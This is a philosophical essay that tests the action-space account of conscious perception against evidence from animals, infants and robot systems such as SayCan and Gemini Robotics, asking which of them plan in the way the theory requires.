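In 2022, Clark and others rebuilt the action-space account using predictive processing. Predictive processing holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors, either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them come true. A system that can look ahead also estimates how much error each course of action would lead to over time, and chooses the one with the least. This quantity, called expected free energy, is lower for actions that bring about the states the system prefers or reduce its uncertainty about the world.

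Self-regulation in advance can't be enough for consciousness, because bacterial colonies and self-driving cars do it too, and people can get through a morning routine without much awareness of it. The rebuilt account therefore keeps the idea of poise. A conscious perceiver must be able to explore several possible futures and compare them with what it wants, not just follow whichever course of action comes out best.

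The rebuilt account adds self-maintenance because the original took a creature's goals for granted, an oversight Hurley called the Myth of the Giving. It starts from bodily needs. For example, a person's blood sugar has to stay within a certain range. She learns that it tends to fall at around one o'clock and that eating at noon prevents this. She comes to expect lunch at noon, and as noon approaches, the fridge and the soup start to stand out for her. She also learns that exactly how her arm moves as she opens the fridge makes no difference, which helps explain why she sees a door she can open and doesn't see anything as detailed as the individual muscle movements it would take.

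A wide range of goals matters because a creature with only a few fixed reactions has nothing to compare. Someone looking at a dessert trolley may want sugar now, want to keep to a diet, and not want to offend the friend who baked the cake. Her goals conflict and cover different lengths of time, so what she sees can't simply trigger a response. The rebuilt account distinguishes this from a more basic sentience, in which an animal's perception of the world changes with the state of its body. For example, a turtle that has just eaten may find a patch of algae less attractive.

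This seems to raise the threshold. The 2011 account required only that perception be available to planning, whereas the new one also requires some control over which possibilities the creature explores, which resembles O'Regan's wider context. The status of basic sentience is also unclear. If it feels like something to be a turtle drawn to algae, experience begins there, and poise explains only a more sophisticated kind. If it doesn't feel like anything, "sentience" is a misleading name for what the turtle has.

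The role of the body is also less definite than it looks. If bodily needs are just one way for a creature to get its goals, the account hasn't moved any closer to Thompson's. It has moved much closer if only creatures with such needs can be conscious, but then its supporters must explain why the origin of a creature's goals should affect whether it has any experience.

### Is there a line at all?

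The capacities in these accounts mostly come in degrees. Creatures can have more or fewer goals, and can plan more or less far ahead. Consciousness may come in degrees as well, or it may begin at a definite point along the scale. It may also be partly up to us where to say that it begins.

A gradualist about the threshold must hold that whether there is anything it is like to be a creature can itself be a matter of degree. This is a stranger claim than the obvious one that experience can be richer or poorer. A person sees less in fog than on a clear day, but there is still something it is like to see fog. A natural objection to gradualism is that even the faintest feeling is a feeling, so each creature must either have some or have none.

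The gradualist can reply that the line is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from other men, and some men are borderline cases. In 2020, Karl Friston, Wanja Wiese and Allan Hobson accepted that consciousness is a vague concept in roughly this way. If a creature were a borderline case, it would be neither clearly true nor clearly false that there was something it was like to be that creature. Nobody can imagine what that would be like, but an argument like one of Silverman's weakens this objection. He points out that when we try to imagine perceiving without thinking about what we perceive, we think about it, and so imagine the wrong thing. Likewise, anyone trying to imagine borderline experience is fully conscious while doing so. This doesn't show that borderline experience is possible.

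*Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* starts from the opposite assumption, that consciousness isn't graded, and quotes Tye's remark that "somewhere down the phylogenetic scale phenomenal consciousness ceases". A gradual change can have a sudden effect, as when steadily cooling water freezes. Physicists can explain why water freezes when it does, but nobody has a similar explanation of why experience should begin with, say, a creature's fourth goal and not its third. Loughlin raises this problem for any theory that treats access as a gradient. Ginsburg and Jablonka may be better placed to answer it, because the abilities behind open-ended learning might work together only once they are all present.

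The action-space account is hard to combine with this view. If seeing something consciously *is* being poised over an action space, and poise comes in degrees, then so does seeing consciously. Supporters of the account could identify consciousness with having at least a certain amount of poise, but they would need a reason for choosing that amount. Ward, Roberts and Clark prefer to say that sleepwalkers are somewhere in between, and this answer fits their theory best.

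O'Regan and Silverman think the question is partly one of definition. O'Regan compares consciousness with life. Biologists stopped looking for a vital spirit and instead explained the various things that organisms do. Silverman adds that whether a virus is alive depends on which definition of "life" is most useful, and he says the same about whether the absent-minded driver is conscious. He says he isn't denying that consciousness is real. On his view, what it is like to be a creature is just its perceiving and thinking, described from its own point of view, and we have to decide which kinds of perceiving and thinking deserve to be called conscious.

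The obvious objection is that whether a creature feels anything can't be a matter of definition. If a newborn would feel pain during surgery without an anaesthetic, how we decide to use the word "conscious" can't change that. O'Regan says that because consciousness is a matter of degree, it can't settle whether babies should have anaesthetics, and that we need other reasons for giving them. But the usual reason for giving a baby an anaesthetic is that the operation would hurt. A definition of consciousness that sets this reason aside seems to be about something other than whether the baby feels pain. The same worry applies when O'Regan (2023) starts from the fact that people tend to agree that there is something it is like to have an experience, since a newborn can't agree to anything.

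Silverman's distinction doesn't remove the difficulty. He says that anything that perceives and acts has capacities we can describe from its point of view. On his account of what it is like to be something, there must then be something it is like to be the absent-minded driver, or any simple creature that perceives and acts. That already puts the threshold quite low. If he then declines to call some of these creatures conscious, he is only using the word for something else.

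Definitions may still explain some of the disagreement. People who agree that the driver would have braked for a child, could have described the car in front and will remember none of it might still disagree about whether she saw the road "consciously", partly because they mean different things by the word. Block, in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" because people use one word for several things. But he doesn't think our choice of definition settles whether the driver experiences anything.

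The claim that consciousness comes in degrees survives the objection better, because there could be a fact about how much a creature experiences even if no sharp line separates a little experience from none. But gradualists still need to explain which things have no experience. A supporter of the action-space account can say that something with one goal and one way of pursuing it has no action space, just as a single point has no length. That rules out experience in the original light-seeking toy, but the account may still imply that the toy with a battery gauge has a very small amount.

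## Which animals and infants would count as conscious perceivers?

The action-space account may credit even a toy with a little experience. Which real animals it counts as conscious depends largely on how demanding "practical reasoning" is. On a thin reading, an animal reasons practically if it could do several things and chooses one by weighing what it perceives against what it wants. A thick reading also requires the animal to be able to work out a course of action before starting, and to use the same information for a different goal. Neither reading requires concepts. Ward, Roberts and Clark connect experience with a readiness to come up with plans, which suggests the thick reading, but the thin one makes it easier to include animals.

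### Toads and worms

When a worm crawls past, a common toad turns towards it and then snaps. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, compared counts of these turns in 20 toads with the activity of cells in the toad's visual system. A black stripe 2.5 millimetres wide moved around each toad against a white background. The toads readily turned towards a stripe that moved lengthwise, as a worm does. They turned less often towards an upright stripe that moved sideways, and less still as it got taller. The activity of one group of cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, followed almost the same pattern.

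Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* reports that electrical stimulation of this area makes a toad try to catch prey that isn't there. Damage to a neighbouring area, which normally inhibits the first, leaves the toad unable to tell worm-like stripes from upright ones. Toads can normally make this distinction as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught any prey. *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination* quotes a remark by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues that a frog, too, can be fooled by "any moving small object".

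This isn't quite a reflex, because toads hunt much less readily in the mating season and can learn. Mesich et al. (2022) describe earlier work in which fire-bellied toads went for an image of prey faster when this earned them food. When the food stopped, toads with moderate training responded less, but toads with extended training kept responding, as one would expect if hunting the image had become a habit.

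A toad will also walk round a fence to reach prey on the other side, or head for a gap if there is one. But if a second, unbroken fence stands behind the first, the toad often goes through the gap and gets stuck between the two. It can see the second fence, because when that fence has gaps, they affect which way the toad goes. It seems to add up the attractions of the gaps and edges it can see, without working out whether any of them leads to the prey.

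Toads therefore fail the thick reading and are a borderline case on the thin one. A toad does choose between approaches depending on where the prey is, but these experiments give little sign that it weighs one goal against another. On the action-space account, a toad consciously sees very little or nothing.

### Bees, gaps and hot feeders

Bumblebees are better than toads at adjusting their behaviour to the size of a gap. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, trained bees to fly through a tunnel between their hive and a feeding area. They sometimes put a wall across the tunnel with a gap between 20 and 60 millimetres wide. They tested seven gap widths and filmed more than 400 flights by bees with wingspans of roughly 18 to 33 millimetres.

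The bees flew from side to side in front of the gap, for longer if it was narrow, and then went through with their bodies turned, some completely sideways. How far a bee turned depended on the gap's width relative to the bee's wingspan, not on the width in millimetres. People similarly turn their shoulders when an opening is less than about one and a half times their shoulder width. The bees' wings still hit the edges on about 40 per cent of flights through gaps as wide as their wingspan.

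This is clear evidence that bees are sensitive to an affordance, but it doesn't show that they reason about it. A bee may not have to compare the gap with its body. Ravi and colleagues suggest that flying experience might calibrate a bee's sense of its sideways speed in wingspans per second. If so, the motion of the gap's edges across its eyes as it flies from side to side would give it the gap's width in wingspans. *Information Is Where You Find It* similarly explains people's judgements of gaps by visual information scaled to their eye height. Orchid bees may use an even simpler method, since *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* reports that they seem to find their way through gaps by brightness. Ravi and colleagues also say that their bees needn't be aware of their own size.

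Better evidence of reasoning comes from bees that have to accept something unpleasant to get something they want. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bumblebees with two pairs of feeders, each pair marked by a different colour. The first pair always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The second held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers then heated the first pair to 55°C. When all four feeders were equally sweet, the share of feeds that bees took from the heated pair fell from 0.5 to about 0.3. The weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed from the heated ones.

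The bees had mostly learned to choose by colour or position before touching anything. They landed on a feeder without drinking 2.45 times on average on their first trip, and only 1.09 times on their last. They were acting on what they remembered about each feeder, which matters because a bee that just recoiled from heat and was drawn to sugar could produce a compromise without weighing anything.

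So on the thin reading, bees seem to reason. But it would then be hard to exclude a toy that learned which coloured lamps charged its battery fastest and which overheated it. Bees use colour for more than finding food. *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues* (2026) describes work in which they learned to steer in a particular direction when they saw a particular colour. For the thick reading, it would be more useful to know whether a bee could apply what it had learned about a colour for one purpose to another purpose without further training.

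### A spider that works out its route

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, often by a roundabout route. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on whether the spiders choose the route in advance. In one, a spider on top of a tower could see two boxes, one containing dead prey and the other bits of leaf, and a raised walkway leading to each. Water surrounded the apparatus, and *Portia* avoids getting wet. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, walk away from the prey, and find the start of the right walkway. As soon as it left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the walkway that had led to the prey. Each had one trial and no training, so none could have learned the route by trial and error.

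*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar test of 15 species of jumping spider. All of them did better than chance, and they seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. So the spiders may succeed by remembering only one target, the foot of the right walkway. But they still had to pick out that target while on the tower, presumably by following the walkway back from the prey with their eyes. This means they worked something out before acting, which the toad between the fences didn't do.

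*Portia* also seems to keep track of the prey it is after. In another experiment, researchers changed the number of prey from one to two, or from two to one, while the spider was on its way and couldn't see them. The spider was then less likely to finish the journey than if the number had stayed the same, even though up to 21 minutes might have passed.

It is less clear whether the spiders can do this for more than one purpose. Experimenters put *Portia* on an island in a tray of water, which it could try to escape by leaping or swimming. They decided beforehand which method would work and made waves with a scoop to help the spider across or push it back. Spiders tended to repeat a method that had worked and switch if it had failed. So did five related species that, like *Portia*, lure other spiders by plucking their webs and varying the signal until it works. Two related species that aren't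 known to hunt this way showed no sign of solving the problem. Cross and colleagues think a flexibility that evolved for hunting has spread to a new kind of problem. This makes *Portia*'s ability a little wider than one of Hurley's islands of practical rationality, though the spiders escaped by trial and error, not planning.

*Portia* therefore meets the first half of the thick reading and perhaps some of the second. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers needn't always start by assuming the simplest explanation. Jumping spiders have relatively large brain areas for learning and memory, and *Portia* hunts many kinds of prey that behave differently, so there is reason to expect complex abilities. That seems sensible, but a complex ability might still involve no experience.

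If planning is enough for conscious sight, *Portia* probably sees consciously with a brain that would fit on a pinhead. Researchers estimate that even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons. It's hard to see why brain size should matter if the spider really does what the account requires, but size seems to be the reason some readers will find the account still too liberal.

### Saving a tool for later

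Apes and crows have done something closer to what people usually call planning. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call report an experiment with three bonobos and three orangutans that had learned to get grapes out of a container with a particular tool. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, each ape saw the container behind a clear panel, along with the right tool and three useless objects. It then had to leave the room for an hour but could take something with it. When it came back, the panel and any tools it had left behind were gone. The apes brought back the right tool on an average of 7 of 16 trials, with individual totals from 2 to 15. Two of them also brought it back about half the time after a night away.

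Daniel Povinelli objected that the apes had used only one of the four objects before, and might have learned to associate carrying it with grapes. Most of them became consistent only halfway through, which fits his explanation. But when the experimenters repeatedly showed the apes grapes and then took them away, two of the four apes in that test never brought the tool and the other two seldom did. Like the rats that pressed a lever less once they disliked the food, the apes mostly didn't act when there was nothing worth getting. An orangutan that had brought the wrong object also reshaped it until it worked. That happened only once, but it is hard to explain by an association with the right tool.

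In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) designed a test to meet objections like Povinelli's. They taught crows that a stick worked one apparatus, a stone a second and a hook a third. A crow then saw one apparatus with meat in it. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it could choose among a ball, a small piece of apple and the three tools. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the apparatus. The crows learned this sequence using only the stick. In the test itself, the apparatus needed either the stone or the hook, so the right tool varied between trials.

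Three crows made 9, 7 and 7 correct choices out of 10, and a fourth made 3. Guessing would have given 2. The researchers think association is unlikely to explain this but can't rule it out. A crow that had learned to connect stones with the second apparatus might pick up a stone because it remembered seeing that apparatus, without thinking about going back. They suggest letting a crow watch someone remove the apparatus before the crow chooses. If it then took the apple, that would mean it chooses the tool for what the tool can get it.

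Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave the crows problems with several stages, each out of sight of the others. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* concludes from their results that the crows can plan up to three steps ahead, using one tool to get another and the second to get food. Results on planning in other birds are more mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that scrub-jays store food where they expect to go without breakfast, while Canada jays don't, and that some findings about animals' planning have failed to replicate.

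Crows and apes are the best candidates for the thick reading, since they choose between several means, keep the chosen one for later, and at least sometimes give up when the goal is gone. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) also describes some evidence about crows' vision that doesn't involve tools. Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained carrion crows to report whether a very faint mark had appeared. A signal showed the crow which movement meant "yes" only after a delay, so the crow couldn't prepare that movement when it saw the mark. Nieder's team linked an early burst of activity in the crows' brains to unconscious detection and a later burst to conscious perception.

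This experiment fits the action-space account unusually well, because the crow had to keep what it had seen ready for whichever action it would need to take. But it has the same weakness as the human evidence. The later activity might reflect the crow's decision about whether there had been a mark, and the experiment can't show that making this decision feels like anything to the crow.

### Babies at the edge

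Infants have to learn what they can do, and relearn it when their bodies change. Adolph (2000) tested nine-month-olds at the edge of gaps in the floor, both in a sitting position, which they had practised for some time, and in a crawling position, which was newer to them. The infants avoided leaning out over gaps that were too wide when they were sitting, but tried to reach across equally risky gaps when they were crawling, and fell in. Adolph points out that babies who were afraid of heights, or who understood that empty space can't hold them up, should have been careful in both positions.

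Something similar often happens when babies start to walk. Twelve-month-olds who have crawled for months are good at judging which slopes and drops they can safely crawl down, but babies of the same age who have just begun to walk are not good at judging which they can safely walk down. But another group of 25 infants faced a real drop and a drop into water three times, as experienced crawlers, as new walkers and as experienced walkers. They were no more likely to fall as new walkers than as experienced crawlers, so some of what they learned from crawling apparently carried over.

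The action-space account allows perceivers to be wrong about what they can do, so a walker who steps off a ledge isn't a counterexample to it. The gap experiment is harder for the account to explain. A baby who holds back when sitting must be able to see that the gap is wide. If the gap looks equally wide to her when she is crawling, then what she thinks she can do has changed without a change in how the gap looks. Defenders of the account can reply that the gap looks different in one respect, whether she can reach across it, and the same in others, because in either position she can follow its edge with her eyes or look from one side to the other. That reply is fair, but, as with the stairs and the broken leg, it means that bodily action explains rather little of how something looks.

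On the thin reading, a baby who crosses a shallow drop to reach her mother but refuses a deep one probably reasons practically. The thick reading is much harder for children to satisfy. Boeckle and colleagues cite a study in which children saw a problem and later had to choose between two attractive objects, only one of which could solve it. Children under five chose at random, even though they remembered the problem. The ability to plan for a specific future need may therefore develop after the age of about four, when Rorty's bright child acquires awareness. If conscious sight required this kind of planning, the account would be on the conservative horn after all.

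Ward, Roberts and Clark don't need to require so much. In their example, someone can work out how to get a cup of tea that she can see now, and many toddlers can manage that. But a newborn can do little more than suck, cry, turn her head and follow a face with her eyes. On their account, either these abilities are enough for a small action space or she doesn't yet see anything consciously. The first option seems much more believable, but it makes it harder to exclude toads, which can also turn towards what they see and follow it.

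### Pain and colour without plans

A creature may not need to plan anything to be in pain. A person with a bad burn may be unable to think about what to do next, but the burn hurts just as much. Defenders of the action-space account could reply that her pain is still part of her planning, since all she wants is to make it stop. But this reply doesn't help with an animal that doesn't plan. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* reports that fruit flies avoid a smell after a single trial pairing it with an electric shock, and still avoid it a day later. A fly could learn this without planning, and the action-space account gives no reason to think the shock hurt it.

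Biologists who study pain in insects tend to look for behaviour that is more than a reflex but less than a plan. They distinguish pain from nociception, which is detecting and responding to damage whether or not it hurts. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* recommends looking at trade-offs between avoiding harm and other needs, because these show that the brain makes a central decision. Gibbons and colleagues found such a trade-off in bumblebees, which put up with heat to get sugar, and call it consistent with pain but "not a formal proof". *Do Insects Have Emotions?* shows how easily one can reinterpret such results. In other experiments, bumblebees given unexpected sugar were more willing to try ambiguous options. This might look like optimism, but the sugar may only have made them keener to feed. A sceptic could say that Gibbons's bees were likewise just keen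 enough on sugar to put up with the heat, though that wouldn't show that the heat didn't hurt.

Ward, Roberts and Clark's theory is about perception, so they could leave pain to another theory. An animal might then feel pain without consciously perceiving anything around it. If that is possible, we can't conclude that an animal has no conscious experience just because it fails to meet their requirement.

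*The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination* mentions that earlier researchers demonstrated colour vision in toads by getting them to snap at dummy prey. On the action-space account, a toad that uses colour only to decide where to snap doesn't see the colour consciously, because it has some of the relevant sorting abilities but can't plan with them. Many people would think this makes something simple, seeing a colour, depend on something complicated, planning. The case of the blindsight patient GY gives the account some support, because he could sometimes tell red from blue without apparently seeing either. But GY can plan, so it's hard to say what his case shows about an animal that hardly plans.

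### Experience from the midbrain

In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein gave an argument for insect experience that doesn't depend on planning. They started from the view that the midbrain is enough for the most basic kind of experience in humans and other vertebrates. The midbrain combines information about the surroundings, the position of the body and the animal's needs into a single model, which the animal uses to choose what to do. They then argued that parts of the insect brain do the same job, so insects have basic experience too.

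Barron and Klein didn't extend this to every animal with nerve cells. A starving roundworm moves around more, but unlike a hungry ant or bee, it doesn't head for a place where it found food before. They took this to show that the worm has no model of itself in its surroundings. The contrast is useful because it distinguishes worms from insects by their behavior as well as their anatomy, even though both respond to hunger.

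Barron and Klein's view and the action-space account disagree most clearly about toads. The tectum, which contains the cells that respond to worm-like stripes, is part of the midbrain. Barron and Klein hold that a toad with a working midbrain has experience, however badly it copes with two fences. The action-space account gives more weight to how well the toad copes with the fences.

Critics questioned both steps of the argument. Brian Key and colleagues, who think that feeling depends on the cortex, rejected the claim about the midbrain. Barron and Klein had drawn on the neuroscientist Björn Merker's descriptions of children born with almost no cortex who smile and laugh, and cry when something upsets them. These children can't tell anyone what they feel, so the critics can say that their smiles are unconscious reactions. But if Merker is right that the children are conscious, they are a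 serious problem for the action-space account, because it is doubtful that they can plan.

Shelley Adamo asked whether Barron and Klein had explained consciousness or redefined it. Even if bees have a model of themselves in their surroundings, someone still has to explain why having one should feel like anything. That is a fair question, but it also applies to Ward, Roberts and Clark's claim that being poised over an action space is enough for conscious perception.

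### What does it mean if an animal fails?

If passing an experiment on planning is sufficient for consciousness, any animal that passes is conscious, but one that fails may be too. If passing is necessary, any animal that fails is not conscious. The action-space account implies that passing is both sufficient and necessary, because on that account conscious perception *is* this kind of availability to practical reasoning. The evidence for the two claims is not equally strong.

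Boeckle and colleagues started training nine crows, but only four reached the final test. One of those, Saturn, made 3 correct choices out of 10, while another, Neptune, made 9. Saturn's low score doesn't show that it couldn't see the stones, since it may have been distracted or bad at this particular task. The psychologist Euan Macphail argued more generally that animals often fail because of their senses, their motivation or the way experimenters set the problem. Cross and colleagues mention that dogs, cats and octopuses facing food behind a see-through barrier usually keep trying to reach it directly before they go around. *Portia* spiders show no such trouble in their own test, but the dogs had to resist food in plain view, so the comparison doesn't show that the spiders plan better than dogs.

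Even reliable failure by a whole species would be hard to interpret. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that rats and rhesus macaques seem unable to prepare for a need they don't currently have, while squirrel monkeys can. Hardly anyone would take this as evidence that only the squirrel monkeys, of the three, are conscious. Defenders of the action-space account would reasonably say that the task requires more planning than their account does. But they haven't said exactly how much planning their account requires, so no experiment so far could show that an animal falls below their threshold.

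The verdicts also depend on what researchers have tested. Veit and colleagues found very little work on whether crows and their relatives trade off one motive against another. The best study they found only observed which wild birds would risk approaching a carcass, so on that evidence alone, the case for practical reasoning would be stronger for bumblebees than for ravens.

Planning therefore makes more sense as a sufficient test, which is how Ginsburg and Jablonka use open-ended learning. Even this relies on an inference from people, who can report what they see when they use it to plan. The inference is fairly safe for apes, whose brains are much like ours. It is weaker for crows, though Nieder's results support it, and weaker still for *Portia*, whose brain may produce similar behaviour in quite a different way.

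The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, also uses evidence to count some animals as conscious without ruling out others. It states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least "a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It adds that people shouldn't ignore this possibility when their decisions affect these animals. Veit and colleagues similarly see a consensus forming about mammals and birds, and continuing disagreement about invertebrates.

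One objection to the declaration is that "realistic possibility" is vague. It could mean a one per cent chance or a fifty per cent chance, and people might reasonably treat a shrimp very differently in the two cases. Another is that much of the evidence is behaviour that an animal might produce without feeling anything, and no number of signatures can change that. Both objections are sound, but they count against a confident claim that insects are conscious, which the declaration doesn't make. Dismissing the possibility would require a test that insects or toads clearly fail, and a good reason to believe that passing it is necessary for consciousness. The action-space account proposes such a test, but its evidence comes almost entirely from people, and that isn't enough to justify treating a toad as though it felt nothing.

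## Which artificial systems would count as conscious perceivers?

Machines are useful test cases for the action-space account because researchers can often examine a machine's design to find out whether it plans, whereas they have to infer this from a toad's behaviour. But, as with Kirk's prawn, someone could know exactly how a machine works and still not know whether it experiences anything.

Ward, Roberts and Clark say little about machines. In *Knowing What We Can Do*, they contrast waking people with "machines and simple systems that respond in a fixed and unthinking way". But they write that agents without language or concepts are "already denizens of experiential space" if they can plan by directly identifying what their surroundings let them do. They don't say such agents must be animals. To apply their requirement to a machine, we must ask whether it grasps its possible actions directly,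 whether the goals it pursues are its own, and whether it can use what it detects for different goals.

A thermostat does none of this. A robot vacuum cleaner is a slightly harder case. The cheapest ones just turn when they bump into something, but others map a flat, plan a route that covers the floor, and return to the charger when the battery falls below a set level. This route planning resembles *Portia*'s, but the vacuum cleaner uses its map only for cleaning, and because it returns at a fixed charge level, it doesn't weigh a dirty floor against a low battery. In this respect it is like the toy with the battery gauge, though it has a better map. On the action-space account, it sees nothing or almost nothing.

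### SayCan: a robot that scored its options

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a robot system built by researchers at Google that explicitly compares what would be useful with what is possible. The system uses a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the room doesn't contain one or the robot can't work it. SayCan was meant to prevent such suggestions.

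The robot had wheels, one arm and a repertoire of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. At each step, a language model scored every skill by how likely its description was to be the right next step for the user's instruction. A separate value function used the camera image to estimate how likely each skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. The researchers had trained it with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed, so the expected reward equalled the probability of success. They call this value function an affordance function.

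SayCan then multiplied the two numbers, because a skill makes progress only if it succeeds and was the right skill to use. The robot performed the skill with the highest product, added it to the list of steps so far, and scored the skills again, repeating this process until the best option was "done".

Here is an invented example. Someone has spilled her drink, and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | How useful | How likely to succeed | Product |
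|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it used only the language model, and would go to the trash can if it used only the value function. Using both, it looks for a sponge. Once it has found one, its chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and it would probably select that skill next.

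Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, human raters judged that it chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84 per cent of the instructions and successfully carried out 74 per cent. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Without the value function, the share of suitable plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67 per cent. The value function made the most difference for 11 instructions that tested whether the robot took its own situation into account, such as an instruction to put a can on the counter when it might already be holding the can. The robot planned 64 per cent of these correctly with the value function and 18 per cent without it.

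SayCan satisfies the thin reading of practical reasoning almost exactly, since it could do several things and picks one by weighing what is possible against what would serve the goal. A separate module computes what is possible, but this doesn't show that SayCan fails to grasp its possibilities directly, since something in a person's visual system presumably computes hers too. How the result is used matters more, and SayCan uses it only in a single multiplication. The language model never receives the camera image or the success scores, so it has no information about why the step it rated highest wasn't chosen, and the value function has no information about the spill. If the sponge is out of reach, the robot can use that fact only to rank the next step. It can't, for instance, report the fact to the user or store it for later.

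SayCan does better on flexibility, because it can use the same estimate about the sponge to respond to a spill or to a request for something to clean with. But it follows one instruction at a time, so it has no competing goals to weigh. I doubt anyone would think this robot consciously sees the kitchen, and the action-space account can explain why it doesn't without referring to what the robot is made of.

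### A planner that watches the room

In Google DeepMind's current robots, the part that plans also receives the camera images. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and a controller, Gemini Robotics 2. The planner takes in video and instructions and selects the robot's next action. The controller turns images and short instructions into movements, and can move a humanoid's whole body, including the fingers. When someone tells the humanoid robot Apollo 2 to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

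In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that the planner uses the controller as a tool, much as a chatbot uses a search engine. The planner issues an instruction, monitors the video while the robot moves, and determines whether the step has finished or gone wrong. It can also plan the next step while the robot performs the current one. In tests, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time about which fifth of a task a robot had reached. Its accuracy was 91.3 per cent when finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

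*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on the previous version, shows that adding the planner improved performance on long tasks. Across eight such tasks, the controller alone got at most 44 per cent of the way on average, even though it could reason in words before moving. With the planner, scores were often near 80 per cent. In one example, packing a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and weather forecast, selects the clothes, and sends the controller an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The controller breaks this into shorter steps, such as picking up the jacket.

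The controller can also change its plan. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, its next written reasoning step was to pick the bottle up with the left hand. Trying another means when one fails is a sign of practical reasoning, though the robot may have learned this recovery from examples.

This system is flexible in a way that SayCan wasn't. Its tasks included choosing items to suit someone's nut allergy and finding ingredients for mushroom risotto, and it sometimes had to search the web to find out which objects were suitable. It also had to remember how a desk was arranged so that it could restore it later. The same jar could matter for its contents in one task and its position in another. It would be interesting to know whether a robot wiping a table would respond to a long-lost ring on it, which the imagined sleepwalker ignored.

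The robots are still clumsy. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates from the company's charts of 76.3 per cent for picking things up from a shelf and 45.7 per cent from the floor. With five-fingered hands, the robot succeeded 92 per cent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent of the time at screwing one in. On the action-space account, this clumsiness hardly matters to whether the robots perceive consciously, because a person whose hands shake badly can see a light bulb as well as anyone else.

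### Whose possibilities and whose goals?

Having a different part of the robot do the moving may not stop the planner from grasping its possibilities directly, because people may be divided in a similar way. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue that the representations that guide movement resemble intentions in coordinating actions by representing outcomes, but that, unlike intentions, they can't be premises or conclusions in practical reasoning. If so, a person's reasoning is also separate from the representations that shape her grip. Ward, Roberts and Clark already accept a division like this when they borrow Goodale and Milner's comparison with a Mars rover and its human operator.

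The more important difference is how loosely the robot's parts are joined. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes the parts as specialists that work as a single system. But Hansen and Xu say that the planner can use any suitable controller, and they tested it with a person moving the robot by remote control. In that test the machine chose what to do and a human worked the arm, which is the reverse of the Mars rover case.

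The action-space account requires a perceiver to take *herself* to be poised to act. A planner that may have a different body for each task has to judge what it can do from descriptions of its tools and from how they perform, much as a foreman judges what a new worker could lift. The foreman can be right that the worker could lift a beam without being poised to lift it himself. Babies also have to relearn what they can do when they start to walk, but they keep the same body long enough to learn it. A planner that kept one body and learned that body's limits would be a better candidate for conscious perception than one that could work with any body.

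Parada describes a new Google DeepMind safety test that measures, among other things, whether the planner can predict that a task is possible and ask a human for help when it is uncertain. Ward, Roberts and Clark expected DF to be able to answer very similar questions about the slot only by trying. A robot that did well on this test with unfamiliar tasks would have an ability that DF lacks.

It might still reach the answer by inference, for example by comparing the height of a shelf with the length of its arm. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* provides some indirect evidence. The planner did better when it could reason for longer before answering, but the benefit was smaller for pointing to places in an image than for answering questions about images and videos. The planner also used the least reasoning for pointing, which includes showing which part of an object to grasp. So, much like people, it may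 find the rim of a bowl fairly directly but have to work out whether the bowl would fit in a cupboard.

The division between planner and controller also allows for a machine version of DF. The controller receives its own images, so it could turn a gripper to match a slot even if the planner hadn't registered the slot's angle. The action-space account would then imply that the robot doesn't see the angle, even if it sees other things.

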